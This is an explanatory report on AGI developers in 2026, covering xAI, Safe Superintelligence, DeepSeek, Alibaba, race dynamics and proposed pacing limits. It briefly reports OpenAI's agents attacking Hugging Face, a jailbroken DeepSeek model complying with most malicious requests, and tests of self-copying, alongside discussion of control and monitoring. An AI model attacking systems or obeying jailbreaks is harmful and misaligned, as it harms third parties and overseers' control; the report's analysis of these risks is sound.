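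Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* puts AI spending at $7.72 billion in the first quarter of 2026, about 2.4 times the quarterly average for 2025. The AI segment lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Musk has also promoted data centres in space, but SpaceX warned investors that these depend on unproven technology and might never become commercially viable, according to Echo Wang (2026) of Reuters.

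Despite all this computing power, Grok 4.5, released in July 2026, was generally less capable than the leading models, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #77*. The centre's director has advised xAI, so the centre had no obvious reason to judge Grok harshly.

"Truth-seeking artificial intelligence" is a vaguer aim than the "good AGI" that Musk announced in 2023, because it doesn't specify how capable the system should be. The merger also left Musk in control. Under the terms in SpaceX's filing, he can elect a majority of the board through shares that carry ten votes each, and can decide any matter that needs shareholder approval. xAI began as a public benefit corporation but had dropped that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust may be weak checks on those companies' leaders, but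 SpaceX's other shareholders have even less chance of stopping Musk.

### Musk's dated forecasts

Musk has often said when he expects AI to overtake people.

| Date of forecast | What Musk expected | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than people in less than five years | Wrong |
| May 2022 | AGI by 2029; he would be surprised if it took longer | Open |
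| April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest person, probably in 2025 and within two years | Wrong for 2025, and not met across most fields by April 2026 |
| October 2025 | A 10% chance, and rising, that Grok 5 would be AGI | Hard to refute, since he gave only a low probability |
| January 2026 | AI smarter than any person by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | Open |

Musk's AGI forecasts were too early in every case where the date has passed. His latest forecast looks more plausible than those did, because the strongest models now do mathematics that very few people could match, though GPT-6 Astra still fell short of the stricter definitions of AGI in September. Musk has been less reliable about his own company. He expected to release Grok 5 by the end of 2025, but in July 2026 xAI was launching Grok 4.5.

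### "One goal and one product"

Sutskever was one of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, though he soon apologised. *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman* (Hetzner, 2024) reported on his new company, Safe Superintelligence, in June 2024. He founded it with Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple, and Daniel Levy, another former OpenAI researcher.

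On its website, Safe Superintelligence calls itself the first "straight-shot" laboratory, with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It plans to improve capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead of them. It argues that having no product cycles protects both safety and progress from short-term commercial pressure. This strategy is nearly the opposite of OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment.

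GZERO Media's *What is "safe" superintelligence?* quotes Sutskever as saying he meant safe "like nuclear safety", as opposed to "trust and safety", internet companies' work on harmful content. By that standard, a chatbot that never insults anyone could still be unsafe. Safe Superintelligence has not published a method for meeting this standard, a threshold at which it would stop, or a test an outsider could apply.

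Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in September 2024 and $2 billion in April 2025, when The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product* put its value at $32 billion. Meta reportedly tried to buy the company soon afterwards. The bid failed, but Meta hired Gross, and Sutskever replaced him as chief executive. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says, "We have the compute, we have the team"* reports that he told staff and investors the company would remain independent.

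### Sutskever's doubts

In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever whether he still planned to go straight to superintelligence. "Maybe," he replied. He still saw a lot of merit in avoiding the "rat race" of the market, which forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he gave two reasons why the plan might change:

- Superintelligence might take a long time, in which case a company without revenue would be hard to sustain.
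- People need to see powerful AI in use, because they can't grasp it from essays.

He said that over the previous year he had come to place more importance on releasing AI "incrementally and in advance", and that this might affect the company's plans. He added that even a straight shot would involve a gradual release, and that the only question was what to release first.

He also described the product differently, as a superintelligence that would learn jobs after its release instead of already knowing how to do all of them. He compared it to a brilliant 15-year-old who starts work as a programmer or a doctor and learns by trial and error. This makes the original plan harder to carry out. The company cannot finish making such a system safe in the laboratory, because after release it will keep acquiring abilities that nobody tested there.

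Sutskever favoured an AI that cares about all sentient life. He thought this might be easier to build than one that cares only about people, since the AI would itself be sentient. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, so such a system might not give people much weight. Sutskever accepted that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion. He said it would help if someone could cap the power of the strongest systems, but he did not know how. Care is a better aim than curiosity for keeping people safe, but neither Sutskever nor Musk explained how to instil the value he chose.

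Patel also pressed Sutskever on money, since OpenAI was reportedly spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, more than the $3 billion Safe Superintelligence had raised in total. Sutskever answered that his rivals used much of their computing power to serve customers and split their research among many projects. He added that researchers had developed the transformer on no more than 64 processors from 2017. He therefore thought a small laboratory could test a new idea, though he agreed that more computing power helps to build the best system.

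### The company in late 2026

On 27 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced that it had invested in Safe Superintelligence and would supply enough of its newest processors to increase the company's computing power roughly tenfold. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever said that he had research "worthy of scaling up". eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) puts the reported investment at $5 billion, which would bring the total raised to about $8 billion, or about $160 million for each of the company's roughly 50 employees.

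Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that Gavin Baker, an investor in Safe Superintelligence, expected its first model within days. FutureSearch's *What form will Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s (SSI) FIRST public release take* (2026) reports that, as of 26 November, the company had released no model, product, paper or demonstration, and that its updates had covered only funding, leadership and computing. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) gives a 3% chance that the company releases or announces something before the end of the year, and a 40% chance that it shows nothing through 2028.

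Sutskever has questioned the plan but has not formally replaced it. The July announcement, made after he raised his doubts, still describes a straight-shot lab with one goal and one product.

### What releases teach and what products cost

Patel made a good case for releasing early. Aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mainly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them, and he saw no reason why AGI should be different. Experience with Grok partly supports his argument. Users quickly discovered that it was consulting Musk's posts, which xAI had either missed or tolerated. But the release that let Grok make sexualised images harmed the people in them, and most of what xAI learned from it was foreseeable. If a superintelligence escaped control, there might also be no chance to correct the mistake.

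Sutskever's point about showing people AI has more evidence behind it now than when he made it. In the same interview, he predicted that AI companies would become "much more paranoid" about safety once their systems felt powerful. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 fit that prediction, but they only partly support the case for public release, because a company can be frightened by its own systems without releasing them. Releases matter more for governments and the public, who otherwise depend on what the companies choose to tell them.

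Events since 2024 mostly support Sutskever's original plan to avoid commercial pressure. xAI released Grok 4 before its safety documents were ready, and OpenAI reportedly gave Sutskever's old Superalignment team too little computing power while it was building products. Companies can resist pressure from customers, though, since Anthropic sells models and still chose the pause that Eadicicco reported.

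Safe Superintelligence is also under pressure, even though it has no customers. Globes reports that some of its investors want progress towards a product. Zvi Mowshowitz jokes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever* that a company without revenue is safe because nobody can judge it by its revenue. That protection lasts only while investors believe in the research, and a tenfold increase in computing will probably make them less patient.

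The bigger weakness of the straight shot is that outsiders cannot check it. xAI discloses less than most of its rivals, but anyone can test Grok and find its faults. Nobody outside Safe Superintelligence can tell whether its safety work is ahead of its capabilities, or whether it has much of either. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) credits the company with a stronger focus on safety than many of its peers, but so far the evidence for this is the company's stated intentions. The company could let independent evaluators study its models without selling anything. Nvidia says it had rare access to the research before investing, but Nvidia is a shareholder and a supplier, and its announcement contains no safety assessment.

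## Chinese developers that name AGI as their goal

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, is the clearest case of a Chinese developer that aims to build AGI. Like Safe Superintelligence, it began as a small research laboratory that could ignore customers, but it releases open-weight models. At least five other Chinese developers name general intelligence or superintelligence as a goal.

| Developer | Stated goal | Where it appears |
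|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | "Unravel the mystery of AGI with curiosity" | Its account on X |
| Alibaba | Artificial superintelligence, with AGI as a step on the way | Chief executive's speech, September 2025 |
| Moonshot AI | AGI | Interviews with its founder, Yang Zhilin, 2024 |
| Zhipu | AGI | Share prospectus |
| MiniMax | Progress towards AGI, under the slogan "Intelligence with Everyone" | Share prospectus |
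| ByteDance's Seed team | New approaches to general intelligence | The team's website |

Zhipu and MiniMax issued prospectuses for share listings in Hong Kong in January 2026. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, but mainly over facts about the business, so stating an ambition to build AGI in one commits a company to very little. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is mainly a media company, and its statement about AGI comes from one research team. Since January 2025, that team has run Seed Edge, a separate programme for long-term AGI research. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said in 2024 that he wanted the company to combine OpenAI's technical idealism with ByteDance's approach to business.

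### DeepSeek's original plan

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, made his fortune with High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. In a May 2023 interview with 暗涌Waves, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), he said that DeepSeek had no direct connection with finance and that he had chosen AGI because it was probably one of the hardest things his team could try next. He accepted that basic research seldom produces quick returns, according to passages translated by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025). High-Flyer funded the work. Liang said venture capitalists wanted products and a way to cash out, which did not suit a company that put research first.

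ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, which translates a second interview from July 2024, credits the laboratory with two design changes that made language models cheaper to run and set off a price war in China:

- **Multi-head latent attention.** A language model stores a record of the earlier text and consults it for each new word. DeepSeek compressed that record, so the model needs less memory.
- **Sparse mixture of experts.** DeepSeek divided the model into many parts, only a few of which work on any one word. Its V3 model of December 2024 had 671 billion parameters but used 37 billion at a time, about 5.5%.

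Liang called AGI DeepSeek's destination and said that limited resources forced the company to look for better designs. He therefore treated efficiency as part of AGI research. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, or 2.8 million processor hours at $2 each. That figure shows that the run was efficient, but it excludes salaries, earlier experiments and failed attempts, so it doesn't show that a newcomer could build such a model for that amount.

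In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through problems step by step, under a licence that lets anyone use, change or sell it. UTS's *What does the man behind DeepSeek want?* quotes an earlier remark by Liang that open-sourcing is "more of a cultural behaviour than a business one". He expected secrecy to give only a short lead, and thought the lasting value lay in what his team had learned. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* reports that he also thought openness would bring a company soft power.

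### Outside investors and a leaked meeting

DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in its first outside funding round, in the spring of 2026. The round broke founder Liang Wenfeng's old rule of "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization", according to an article translated by the China newsletter Sinocism (2026). Liang put in 20 billion yuan, the internet company Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. A national AI investment fund supplied 1 billion, or about 2% of the total.

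Much of what outsiders know about Liang's current plans comes from a leaked transcript of his meeting with potential investors that May. DeepSeek did not confirm that the transcript was authentic (Feng, 2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*), but it has some independent support. About a month before the leak, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) cited a source who said Liang had repeatedly told investors he was committed to AGI. The source also said DeepSeek wanted to do anything that made its models more intelligent and nothing else.

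In the translated extracts in Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, Liang describes continual learning as the main unsolved problem. A model capable of it would keep learning after its training, as people do, but he admits that nobody has found a method that works. He also wants each model to help DeepSeek build the next one, and cares more about its usefulness to his own researchers than to customers. He expects this to speed up progress, but doesn't expect AGI to arrive at a single moment. His plan resembles the automated research that OpenAI and Anthropic are pursuing, though he said DeepSeek's AI still worked only alongside people.

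ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that DeepSeek tries to limit assigned tasks to half of its employees' working time and lets them choose their own research for the rest. However, Liang said that about half of the core researchers were labelling training data, which DeepSeek could not afford to do on the scale of American companies. He also wanted to concentrate on a general-purpose agent, starting with coding. DeepSeek once considered closing its chatbot because it had so little interest in consumers. Liang hoped to earn a few hundred million dollars from business customers in 2026, and he thought DeepSeek could survive by selling access to its models if technical progress stopped.

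The leak disrupted DeepSeek's next funding round, which the company suspended in July, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral*. By October, DeepSeek had raised about $15 billion, Gonzalez (2026) reports in *China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B*. Yicai Global lists the state-owned companies China Mobile and China Telecom among the new investors in *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*.

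DeepSeek still aims to build AGI and still releases open models, but it no longer depends on Liang's money alone. His large contribution to the first funding round helped him stay in charge. A stock-market listing, which Gonzalez says analysts expect soon, would make it harder for him to delay products in favor of research.

### Chips and open models

American export controls restrict sales of the best AI chips to China. In 2024 Liang said that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but access to those chips. ChinaTalk reports that Huawei has since allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950 processors. By comparison, xAI's first large data centre had 100,000 Nvidia processors in 2024. Liang told investors that bigger Chinese companies needed Huawei's chips more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He said DeepSeek bought from Huawei mainly to support Chinese hardware.

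DeepSeek already uses Huawei's chips for inference (running a finished model). TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has published the software it uses to run V4.1 Flash on them. Chu's *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (2026) reports that DeepSeek wants to help other teams use Chinese hardware too.

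Training is harder, because thousands of processors must work together for weeks and a fault in a few can interrupt them all. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Huawei's chips and had gone back to Nvidia's. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) describes a plan to try again with the next main model. The plan is not official, and TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) traces it to a Chinese newspaper that cited industry sources.

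Publishing models partly makes up for a shortage of chips, since customers and other cloud companies can run the models on their own machines. DeepSeek earns nothing when a company installs a model itself, but it charges businesses that use the model on DeepSeek's servers. Rivals can sell access to the same model, which keeps prices low. This suits Liang, who expects large profits in the industry to disappear anyway.

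Chinese open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Dario Amodei estimates that the gap is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Neither figure measures how well Chinese developers would do without American models to learn from. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training material.

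### Alibaba's superintelligence and its cloud business

Alibaba is best known for online shopping, but it also runs China's largest cloud computing business. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* translates the speech in which its chief executive, Eddie Wu, set out his path to superintelligence in September 2025. He defined AGI as a system with general cognitive abilities like a person's, and expected it to free people from 80% of routine work. AI would then go further in the last of three stages:

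1. AI learns from the knowledge that people have written down, until it approaches the best human performance in many subjects.
2. AI acts in the world under human direction, using tools and writing software. Wu thought the industry had reached this stage.
3. AI improves itself. It learns directly from data about the physical world and upgrades its own training methods and design.

In the speech, Wu said only that AGI seemed inevitable. *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (Zhang, 2025) reports that six weeks later he called the second stage AGI and said it had already arrived. He had already placed the industry at that stage in September, so he seems mainly to have renamed it.

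The rest of the speech was about what Alibaba sells. Wu predicted that large models would replace today's operating systems and run on "super AI clouds", of which the world might have only five or six. He wanted Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, to become the "Android" of AI. Google gives Android to phone makers and earns money from the services that run on it. Similarly, developers who build on free Qwen models may later rent Alibaba's computers. Alibaba (2025) said it would spend more than the 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) it had already budgeted for AI infrastructure over three years.

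A year later, Wu had shifted his emphasis towards sales. 北京商报's *云栖搭台 阿里AI等爆款* (2026), a report in a Beijing business newspaper, contrasts his talk of superintelligence in 2025 with his new message that intelligence is becoming a mass-produced commodity. Alibaba's AI cloud and computing services brought in about 48.4 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, while the company's capital spending was about 67.7 billion. LiveNews.co.nz's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the company aims to have more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032.

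Alibaba still aims to build superintelligence. *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* (李, 2026) reports that it plans Qwen models with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters, which the company describes as a move towards superintelligence. Wu plans to get there through recursive self-improvement. In one experiment, Qwen3.8-Max worked for more than a month without human involvement, building its own training data, designing tests and looking for its own faults. After 33 rounds of this and other training, its score on the Artificial Analysis index of model ability rose from 40 to 45. Alibaba does not say how many of the five points came from the other training. In a separate test, the model worked for over 60 hours on the design of a chip component and reduced its area by 42%.

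Liang and Wu both want AI to help build better AI, but their strategies otherwise differ. Liang told investors that world models, which simulate physical surroundings, were irrelevant to raising intelligence, while Alibaba showed one at its 2026 conference, along with models for speech, images, video and music. Every step of Wu's plan calls for more cloud computing. He may sincerely believe in superintelligence, but Alibaba would have good reason to build many of the same data centres even if he did not.

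### Safety commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign a set of safety commitments. MiniMax and another Chinese developer, 01.AI, joined later. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, with thresholds for severe risks. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. None of the three Chinese companies published a framework by the deadline. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and ByteDance did not sign.

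In December 2024, more Chinese companies joined a domestic pledge organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China. Its 17 original signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data, be more open about their systems and support research on the safety of advanced AI. The pledge covers some of the same work as the Seoul commitments, but it has no capability thresholds and no promise to stop.

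At the end of 2025, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu had no public framework comparable to those of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published the most detailed Chinese framework in July 2025 with the consultancy Concordia AI. The framework sets "red lines" that a model must never cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings, but it does not bind any company.

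Chinese companies test chatbots before offering them to the public because regulators require it. The official standard lists 31 kinds of risk, most of them about content, such as political material, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A model could pass without anyone checking whether it would help someone make a biological weapon or resist human control.

DeepSeek published its fullest account of safety testing with the Nature version of its R1 paper in September 2025. It rated the model on its own as moderately safe, about the same as GPT-4o, and as safer when a separate system screened questions and answers. People who download the model get that screening only if they add it themselves. The same month, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a later version of R1 with a common jailbreak. That version complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, while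 the American models in the test complied with 8%.

DeepSeek may do more safety testing than it publishes. The South China Morning Post reported in September 2025, citing one person familiar with the matter, that the company had tested whether its models could copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks. DeepSeek has not published the results, so outsiders cannot tell what it found or what result would have delayed a release.

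ChinaTalk notes that the dangers of AGI never came up in Liang's meeting with investors. Most founders would not raise them in a fundraising meeting, though American laboratory heads discuss them even when raising money. Liang has given no comparable public account of what could go wrong. Wu mentioned human coexistence with superintelligence in his 2025 speech, but only to say that he was optimistic.

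### Whether Chinese companies are racing to AGI

Wu's speech surprised people who follow Chinese technology. *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (afraw, 2025) calls it the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence, after years of cautious talk about practical uses. Alibaba's experiments with self-improvement and DeepSeek's plan to use each model to build the next make these goals hard to dismiss as slogans.

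Most of the money, however, comes from ordinary applications. In the first half of 2025, Zhipu earned about 85% of its revenue by installing models on customers' own systems. MiniMax earned about 70% of its revenue from consumer apps in the first nine months of that year. In *阿里云WAIC论坛*, 赵 reports that Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer predicted at a July 2026 forum that customers would soon pay for tasks completed by AI agents. Government policy also favours using AI across the economy.

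In an interview translated in CSET's *Mu-ming Poo*, the neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo sees even DeepSeek as an example of China's talent for putting technology to wide practical use. His view fits the way Chinese companies and government offices adopted R1 better than it fits Liang, who had little interest in consumers.

Spending suggests that Chinese companies are not trying to match the American effort. DeepSeek raised about $22 billion in two rounds, roughly a sixth of what Anthropic had raised by the autumn of 2026. Alibaba's capital spending in the second quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $40 billion a year, a little more than half of Meta's in 2025. Chip shortages may explain part of the difference, so lower spending does not prove that Chinese companies want AGI less.

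DeepSeek does not seem to be hurrying to build AGI. Its researchers rarely work overtime, according to ChinaTalk, and Liang does not talk as though he must beat the Americans by a certain date. The available evidence suggests that DeepSeek is seriously trying to build AGI, and that Alibaba is pursuing superintelligence alongside a cloud business that does not depend on it. The statements from Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot and ByteDance are weaker evidence of serious intent, because those companies could sell much the same products without aiming for AGI.

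American developers often cite Chinese competition as a reason not to slow down. That argument depends more on whether Chinese companies would keep making progress if American companies slowed down than on whether they are racing now. DeepSeek's own research and Alibaba's self-improvement experiments suggest that they could. But if much of Chinese companies' progress depends on learning from American models, a slowdown in the United States would slow them too.

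## Why the companies say they cannot slow down alone, and what they propose instead

The race argument is that a careful company should build AGI because less careful ones will build it anyway. American developers often have Chinese companies in mind when they make this argument, but they also make it about one another. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". OpenAI's 2023 post *Governance of superintelligence* gave two reasons for building such systems: they would lead to a much better world, and stopping other people from creating them would be risky and difficult. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft also describe a race, and both want companies and governments to coordinate to control it.

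A company that makes the race argument claims that AGI will arrive without it and that its own participation makes the result safer. Even if the first claim is true, the second may be false, because each new competitor gives the others another reason to hurry.

### A mathematical model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modelled a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. The model has five variables:

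- **n** is the number of teams.
- **c** is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- **µ** is the importance of capability compared with risk-taking. When µ is low, a team can gain a lot by cutting corners.
- **s** is a team's safety level, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- **e** is the enmity between teams, from 0 (a team does not mind who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

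Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability c minus its safety level s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

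Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team lowers its level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point, a gain of 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra 1% risk of disaster, a loss of 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams make the cut. The gain from each further cut shrinks as safety falls, and at a level of 0.5 the gain and the loss are both 0.005. The teams stop there, with a 50% chance of disaster.

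If both teams agreed on complete safety, each would win half the time without a disaster, for an expected value of 0.5, compared with 0.25 at the equilibrium. But a team that moves to complete safety alone is worse off, which is what the companies mean when they say they cannot slow down alone. If its rival stays at 0.5, it wins only one race in eight, and its expected value falls to 0.125.

The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

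| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the risk. Having more teams usually increases it, but can reduce it if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability.

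Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know one another's capabilities. The leader then needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the runner-up. With an enmity of 1, a leader whose capability is 0.2 above the runner-up's chooses a safety level of 0.2. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take risks with safety.

Armstrong and colleagues did not examine a team that joins the race to make it safer, but their model can be applied to that case. If a third team that insists on complete safety joins the two teams at a safety level of 0.5, it wins only about 4% of the time, even if the others don't react, and lowers the risk of disaster only slightly, from 50% to 48%. If it behaves like its rivals instead, all three settle at a safety level of one third, and the risk in the model rises to 67%.

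### How well the model fits the companies

The model fits the present situation. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Safety work takes time, staff and computing power that the companies could use to build better AI systems. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all changed their safety frameworks to take account of what rivals do. They also know a lot about each other's progress, because the companies publish test results and hire each other's staff.

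The model differs from the real industry in other ways. It has one finish line and one winner, while real companies release many models and share the market. Only the winner can cause a disaster, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, when no company had won the race. Precautions in the model can only slow a team's progress. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that a system may have to be safe in some respects to work in the real world, and suggested adding a government regulator. A careful company can also publish safety research or set a standard that others copy, as Anthropic hopes to do. Nobody knows the real values of µ and e, so the percentages show whether a change raises or lowers the risk, but they are not forecasts.

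OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their work in 2026 without any agreement with rivals, and Anthropic's shares rose after it announced its delay. These pauses lasted only weeks, so they show that a company can slow down briefly by itself, but not that it could do so for a year.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, employees of the leading companies asked for a way to slow down together. They wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed for "pacing", their word for deliberately controlling the speed of frontier AI development across companies and countries. They were mainly worried that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems.

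The statement had 1,134 signatories at its launch on 28 July, according to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later reached 1,171. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it officially. Some of the people who signed were in charge of the research that the tools would slow:

- **Anthropic:** chief executive Dario Amodei and co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Christopher Olah
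- **OpenAI:** chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen
- **Google:** Anca Dragan, who leads work on AI safety and alignment, and Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer
- **Meta:** chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and head of AI research Dawn Song
- **Thinking Machines Lab:** chief scientist John Schulman

The signatories asked only for the option to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. They did not name a date or level of capability at which pacing should start, and they promised nothing about their own work. Some wanted more, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. Schulman wanted the laboratories to start designing pacing mechanisms before the government got involved. This was reasonable, since companies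 can share measurements and invite inspectors without waiting for the government.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all. He was responding to an essay that Amodei published in September, but the objection applies to any pacing scheme that the companies design. Karpf agrees that an unregulated race is likely to end badly. He also notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares, with talk of a $30 trillion market. Anthropic would therefore benefit from a slowdown that kept the companies in their current order.

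The July signatories partly avoided this problem by turning to the government, but the government's first response was weak. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the accord President Trump and six companies signed in September relies on voluntary internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

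Amodei wants federal law to go further. In September he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November he proposed principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic was already taking towards them, including the waiting period before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Under such a law, an American company could no longer argue that its American rivals would use the delay to overtake it, but it could still make that argument about rivals abroad.

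### Perplexity as a speed limit

OpenAI's proposal concerns what to measure. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text it has not seen before. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Suppose it gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens that came next. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that, 1/4, is their geometric mean. Perplexity is 1 divided by this mean, so it is 4, and the model's predictions were about as uncertain as a guess among four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, here about 1.39, and call it the loss.

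Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers mostly harness the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict, so progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI. He published OpenAI's own perplexity scores on 22 November, although he knew they would give competitors a clearer view of the company's position. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that perplexity fell by roughly 2% a year until early 2026 and has fallen by roughly 14% a year since then (about 0.022 and 0.156 a year in its logarithm).

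*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's main proposal, which is for developers to agree on a limit based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross it until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's chain of thought. Pachocki expects models to gain more transformative abilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2. He also expects the main ways of checking models to work less well by then.

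On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman want the rules to apply to everyone because OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

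The proposal does not specify what the first limit would be, who would inspect the companies, or what the penalty would be. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because OpenAI will find it harder to oppose a specific limit now that it has accepted the principle. But so far the proposal does not rule out anything that OpenAI might want to do.

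### Problems with the measure

Perplexity scores from different companies are hard to compare directly because companies can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. In the example above, the model gave the passage a probability of 1/64, for a perplexity of 4. If another company's model gave the passage the same probability but split it into six tokens, its perplexity would be 2, although both models predicted the text equally well. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic closer to any limit. OpenAI staff replied that this was easy to adjust for. They are probably right, since testers can give every company the same hidden text and divide by the number of characters instead of tokens.

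A more serious problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Companies then improve their models with reinforcement learning, which a limit on perplexity would not restrict. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Don't Worry About the Vase, that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores though they were released almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. A limit that GPT-4 could meet would therefore have allowed GPT-5.2.

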